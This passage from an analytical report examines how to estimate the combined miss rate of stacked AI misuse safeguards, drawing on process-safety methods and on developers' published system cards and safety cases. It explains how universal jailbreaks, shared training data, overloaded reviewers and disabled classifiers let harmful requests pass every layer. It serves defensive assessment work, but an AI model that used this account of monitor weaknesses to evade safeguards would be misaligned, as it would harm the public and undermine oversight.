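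Suppose the alarm and the automatic shutdown in the petrol example close the same valve, which fails on one demand in 200. The alarm layer still fails with probability 0.1 overall and the shutdown with probability 0.01. Removing the valve's contribution leaves failure probabilities of about 0.095 for the rest of the alarm layer and 0.005 for the rest of the shutdown. The pair fails if the valve fails or if both of these remainders do:

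0.005 + 0.995 × 0.095 × 0.005 ≈ 0.0055.

Multiplying the two layers' overall failure probabilities would give 0.001, and crediting only the shutdown would give 0.01. With the fault-tree figure, the accident frequency is about 4.3 in a million per year, so the depot still needs more protection, but less than if the alarm were not credited.

HSE expects a detailed analysis of this kind, typically including a fault tree, when a company wants credit for layers that share parts. It also suggests fault trees or a full quantitative risk assessment when an accident could have several outcomes or seriously harm people outside the site, or when a site needs a large risk reduction. It sets no numerical threshold. Chambers and colleagues thought a full assessment might have been more appropriate for company C, which had considered an explosion that could kill 50 people off site.

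For a shared valve, the analyst needs only the valve's failure probability. Separate parts can also fail from the same hidden cause, and to account for this the analyst must add a common-cause term to the fault tree, such as a beta factor, whose value is hard to choose. The limits on ordinary control systems still apply when an analyst uses a fault tree. Company B used one to estimate that its gauging system would cause 0.04 dangerous failures a year, and the reviewers rejected the figure because it was below the standard's minimum.

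### How much depends on the independence check

The table applies the method to the filter, classifier and reviewer. IEC 61511 does not cover AI safeguards, so the last row is only an illustration.

| Assessor's finding | Credit allowed | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers are independent | All three miss rates | 0.0001 |
| The filter and the classifier share a component | Classifier and reviewer | 0.001 |
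| All three share a component | Reviewer only | 0.02 |
| All three run on one ordinary control system but are otherwise separate | Two credits of 10 | 0.01 |

In the first three rows, the method moves from independence to the worst-case bound one layer at a time. Each decision about a shared component changes the result by a factor of 10 or 20, more than most plausible errors in the miss rates would.

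The method has strict rules for which layers qualify but makes no further allowance for shared failures among those that do. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the classifier's and the reviewer's misses overlap completely, their expected joint miss rate is 0.0029, almost three times the 0.001 credited to them. That 10% may be optimistic, because many of the Buncefield analyses had problems with independence. Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination*, a consultancy's technical note, warns that even experienced analysts can miss common causes.

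The limits in IEC 61511 partly protect against a poor check. The combined credit for layers in an ordinary control system cannot exceed 100, no matter how many layers an analyst finds. An assessor of AI safeguards could similarly limit the credit for layers that share a platform or an underlying model, but would have to base the limit on tests of AI systems.

Independence is harder to check for AI safeguards. An engineer can trace two alarms back to the same controller. But Yang's judges came from different companies and still often missed the same actions, and a check for shared components would probably have classed them as independent and allowed their miss rates to be multiplied. AI safeguards should therefore have to pass both a design review and a joint test to qualify as independent.

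## How AI developers and AI rules treat stacked safeguards

Process-safety analysts may multiply the failure probabilities of two layers only after showing that the layers are independent. AI developers follow no comparable rule. They describe their layers, test some of them separately and pay people to attack the whole system, but no developer appears to publish a miss rate for the whole stack calculated from the miss rates of its separate layers.

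### What developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs monitors while it answers, restricts some capabilities to vetted users and reviews suspicious accounts. It trains the biology refusals separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". The aim is sensible, but OpenAI's account of the safeguards gives no measured correlation, so readers cannot tell how well the separate training worked.

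An assessor also can't combine the published scores into a joint miss rate. Without its production safeguards, the model refused 97.3% of one set of biological jailbreak attempts, 98.2% of a more severe set and 91.5% of a cybersecurity set. OpenAI notes that these figures measure one layer. It tested its misuse monitor on different material, which mixed borderline traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. Because the test sets differ, the assessor can't multiply the two miss rates or use the smaller one as a worst-case bound for both sets.

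The misuse monitor counts as one layer because a fast classifier flags messages and a slower reasoning model decides what to block only among those. Harm gets past the monitor if *either* part misses it. If the classifier missed 2% of harmful responses and the reasoning model missed 5% of those it received, the monitor would miss 6.9% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069). Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the parts were redundant layers, would give 0.1%. OpenAI avoids this mistake by testing the monitor end to end.

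The closest figure to a joint miss rate comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. It tested a safeguarded version of Astra with requests that it thought the system should refuse. The system refused 82.9% of them, and the other 17.1% got past every safeguard in that version. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. SecureBio had observed in its earlier assessment that answers to such requests vary widely in risk, so 17.1% is not the share of requests that produced serious harm.

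In tests of deliberate attacks, OpenAI reports that automated searches against the model and safeguards together found new jailbreaks that gave help with developing exploits, and that it added mitigations. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI says part of the automated search used 200,000 GPU-hours, but computing time can't be converted into a miss rate. The outside testers could see which stage had blocked them, so OpenAI could start to estimate how far the layers overlap by tabulating that feedback. It may have done so already, since the public text summarises a longer internal report.

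Anthropic makes a stronger claim about its combined safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes safeguards that are each imperfect but together make the model very difficult to misuse. The post gives no figure for how well they work together. Its only relevant percentage concerns one known attack, a bypass that Amazon researchers found and that led the US government to restrict the model for over two weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier against that attack, and it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

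A successful jailbreak is a joint miss by every layer that acts before the answer arrives, and some misses matter more than others. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws that the bypass had exposed. It is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed criteria are how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. An assessor needs both this scale and a miss rate, which measures how often jailbreaks succeed but none of these four criteria.

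The worst kind of joint miss is a universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a domain. In its May 2025 report on safeguards for more dangerous models, Anthropic called highly effective universal jailbreaks the most concerning techniques. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report assesses risk one threat at a time, treats publicly known universal jailbreaks separately, and gives its overall ratings in words. The company's August report raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

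Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer argues either that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that mitigations prevent people from misusing a capability it has. For the second argument, the developer would have to state how much protection its stacked safeguards provide.

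A textbook by Darapaneni and colleagues does give an explicit rule for combining layers, which is to multiply their miss rates. In their document assistant, this gives 6% for direct prompt injection, a fifth of the worst-case bound. Instructions hidden in a retrieved document get past the model, input classifier and output filter 42% of the time. Adding a second model that reads untrusted text but has no permissions cuts this to 4.2%, against a worst-case bound of 10%. They accept that the layers may not be independent, but defend multiplication as a starting point because it shows which attacks only one layer can stop. The worst-case bound shows this too, since it also starts from each layer's miss rate for each attack.

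### A safety case measured in time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that measures how long people take to defeat its safeguards, then estimates how many would-be attackers that delay would deter. The attackers considered are novices with less than $30,000. This method avoids combining miss rates.

First, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents one route to large-scale harm. A red team, paid to behave like attackers, tries to get useful answers from the protected assistant. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1 by how helpful it is compared with an unprotected model's answer. The result is a curve showing how many requests each tester had fulfilled after a given time.

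The developer then shifts a second curve, which shows a novice's chance of causing the harm after investing a given time with an unprotected model. Let Q be the number of requests a novice makes per day and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q days.

Suppose a novice with an unprotected model needs 150 requests over 30 days for a 4% chance of success, and has no chance before then. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another 60 days, the novice needs 90 days for the same chance. Of ten novices who try each year, perhaps five would persist for 30 days but only one for 90. The safeguards therefore cut expected successes from 0.2 to 0.04 a year. The developer then subtracts the successes expected if the model did not exist, multiplies the difference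 by the damage per success and compares the result with a risk limit.

Most of these inputs come from expert judgment. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is better than no model. The safety case also needs a red team that is at least as skilled as the novices and has access to the same resources, including any jailbreaks sold on black markets.

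### Where dependence enters the safety case

The red team attacks refusal training and the input and output classifiers together. If one trick defeats all three, the red team needs less time and the curve reflects the shorter time, so the developer never has to estimate how correlated the safeguards' failures are.

Account bans are simulated in the main test, because constant bans would interrupt it. The system tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Measuring these separately can hide a dependence between how often attackers get banned and how quickly they can replace an account.

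For example, suppose half of all attackers use stolen accounts. They can replace a banned account in one hour, so they are careless and lose 20 accounts. The other attackers need 20 hours to replace an account and lose only two. Multiplying the average number of bans (11) by the average replacement time (10.5 hours) gives a delay of about 116 hours. The true delay is 20 hours for the first group and 40 for the second, an average of 30. The developer could avoid overstating the delay by using the fastest replacement time, one hour, which gives an average of 11 hours.

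Clymer and colleagues also consider a complete joint failure, simulating a universal jailbreak that leaves the assistant behaving as if it had no safeguards. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross the limit because novices need time to exploit the jailbreak. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month, so the deployment passes. US nuclear reviewers ask a similar question about digital protection systems.

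This is stricter than the worst-case bound, which would still credit the strongest layer. But it works only for slow harms. If a few answers could cause a disaster within days, a one-month response would come too late, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

The safety case does explicitly assume independence, but between separate misuse attempts. If one jailbreak helps many attackers at once, their successes will cluster. Clustering alone doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it makes a very bad year more likely, which matters to a regulator who cares about more than the average.

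### The EU Code and US state laws

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainty about how well mitigations work, including the possibility that someone will circumvent or disable them.

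The Code doesn't specify how large this margin should be or how to combine safeguards. A developer could multiply the miss rates of the filter, classifier and reviewer to get 0.0001, apply a tenfold margin and claim 0.001, which is still twenty times lower than the worst-case bound of 0.02. A regulator could reasonably object that the margin ignores dependence.

Anthropic uses "safety margin" differently, to mean setting its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It chose a wider margin for its Fable 5.1 model because the model's cyber capabilities had increased. This should lower the classifiers' miss rate while causing more false alarms, but it doesn't account for harmful requests that also get past the other layers.

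California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, apply mitigations and use outside parties to judge whether those mitigations work. It does not specify how to combine the effects of several safeguards. A developer could assume independence, assume worst-case dependence or test the safeguards together, and the public would learn which only if the developer included that detail in its framework.

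New York's RAISE Act also relies on published frameworks, and Illinois has added independent audits. An auditor could ask how a developer calculated the credit for its safeguard stack. But if the auditor checked only whether the developer had followed its own framework, the developer would pass even if the framework's rule for combining safeguards was bad.

### Conditions for borrowing from nuclear and process safety

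The beta factors, caps and independence checks used for industrial equipment depend on conditions that AI stacks mostly do not meet. AI assessors may be tempted to borrow them because they have no rule of their own for crediting stacked safeguards.

| Condition | Redundant plant equipment | AI safeguard stack |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded joint failures | Tests and repair reports reveal many of them | Met in testing, rarely in use |
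| Stable population of demands | Mostly met | Not met |
| Physical separation | Protects against fires, floods and shared wear | Possible, but gives little protection against shared blind spots |
| Slow change | Mostly met | Not met |
| No adaptive adversary | Usually assumed in reliability estimates | Not met |

Testing can produce many recorded failures, but after deployment developers can rarely tell from the logs when a harmful request got past every safeguard. Bug bounties and outside researchers find some of these cases, but they don't show how many harmful requests the stack received in total.

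OpenAI's jailbreak tests show how much the *population of demands* can shift. Automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. On the high-risk biology set, the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI warns that Sol's score doesn't represent real traffic. Astra's 2.7% miss rate may also not hold against prompts written to defeat Astra, although half of the test prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training.

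*Physical separation*, such as running classifiers in different data centres, protects against a local outage but not against shared blind spots. For software that reads text, useful separation means giving each layer different training data, a different model and different information.

AI safeguards also change far faster than valves. Anthropic ran bug bounties on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers in less than five months of 2026. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours. At that pace, some joint test results would be out of date before anyone finished analysing them.

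Attackers adapt, and automation is making them faster. Anthropic compared an automated attack system with the best human entries in its bounties, on eight questions and the three generations of classifiers. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. A developer can use the same kind of system to retest its stack after each change, which partly offsets how quickly versions change.

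An AI stack therefore does not fully meet any of the five conditions while in use. A numerical beta factor or cap taken from industrial equipment would have no empirical basis for such a stack, but the industrial procedures are still useful. An assessor can look for shared parts, assume a joint failure and check the response, or refuse credit until the developer shows that two layers differ.

### A four-part stack

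A chatbot might have an input classifier, a model trained to refuse, an output classifier and a team that reviews suspicious accounts. Suppose the input classifier misses 10% of harmful prompts, the model answers 5% of harmful prompts, the output classifier misses 8% of harmful answers, and the reviewers miss 10% of harmful accounts. Multiplying these four rates gives 0.00004.

That number has no clear meaning, because it combines rates for prompts, answers and accounts. Account review can stop a campaign that needs many answers, but it usually acts after the first harmful answer has reached the user, so it can't reduce the miss rate for a single request.

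Even for a campaign, the review depends on the other layers. Suppose the reviewers open a case once the classifiers have flagged an account twice, and an attacker needs 20 requests. If the classifiers flag each request with probability 0.5, the reviewers will almost certainly see the account. If the attacker has a jailbreak that lowers the probability to 0.01, they will see it less than 2% of the time. An excellent record on ordinary offenders would therefore be weak evidence of how well the reviewers would perform against this attacker.

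The way OpenAI links its layers can add to this problem. OpenAI gives accounts it considers risky a version of the model that refuses more requests. If its monitors never flag an attacker's account, the attacker escapes both the review and the stricter refusals.

Several other shared elements would defeat a claim that the layers are independent.

| Shared element | How it causes joint misses | Evidence that would help |
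|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both classifiers and the refusal training leave out the same topic or disguise | Joint tests on cases written by people who have not seen the training data |
| Base model | The chatbot and the output classifier misread the same text | Fewer joint misses after moving the classifier to another base model |
| Vendor | One supplier's definition of harm, or one faulty update, affects both classifiers | Notice of every update, with a joint test after each one |
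| Reviewer workload | A surge of flags leaves harmful accounts unread | Known harmful accounts placed in the queue on the busiest days |

Changing the vendor is weak evidence of independence without a joint test, as Yang's judges showed. Layers can also depend on each other through reviewer workload, which is easier to overlook. Suppose a team can read 500 accounts a day, and a stricter classifier raises the number flagged each day from 500 to 1,000. Half will go unread. If the team picks accounts at random, even perfect reviewers would miss half of the harmful accounts flagged, so improving the classifier would have weakened human review.

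Several layers can also be switched off at once. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on its contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. In the four-part stack, suppose 2% of harmful requests arrive through a channel where both classifiers are off, and the three automated layers are otherwise independent. The joint miss rate for those layers rises from 0.0004 to 0.98 × 0.0004 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.0014. The worst-case bound of 0.05 still holds because it relies only on the model's refusals, which work in both channels.

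The developer needs to count joint misses directly to claim a miss rate below 0.05. Suppose testers send 10,000 harmful prompts. The input classifier lets 1,000 through, the model answers 100 of those, and the output classifier passes 40 of the answers. The joint miss rate is 0.004, and the upper end of its 95% interval is about 0.0055. The model answered 10% of the prompts it received, twice its usual rate, and the output classifier missed 40% of the answers, five times its usual rate. These results would rule out independence, but they would justify crediting the stack with a miss rate of about 0.0055, roughly a ninth of the worst-case bound, for attacks like those in the test.

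Account review needs a separate test in which people run whole campaigns from new accounts, sometimes using jailbreaks that the classifiers rarely flag. The developer should also have the reviewers examine a random sample of unflagged accounts. Without that sample, the developer can't claim that the reviewers provide an independent layer.
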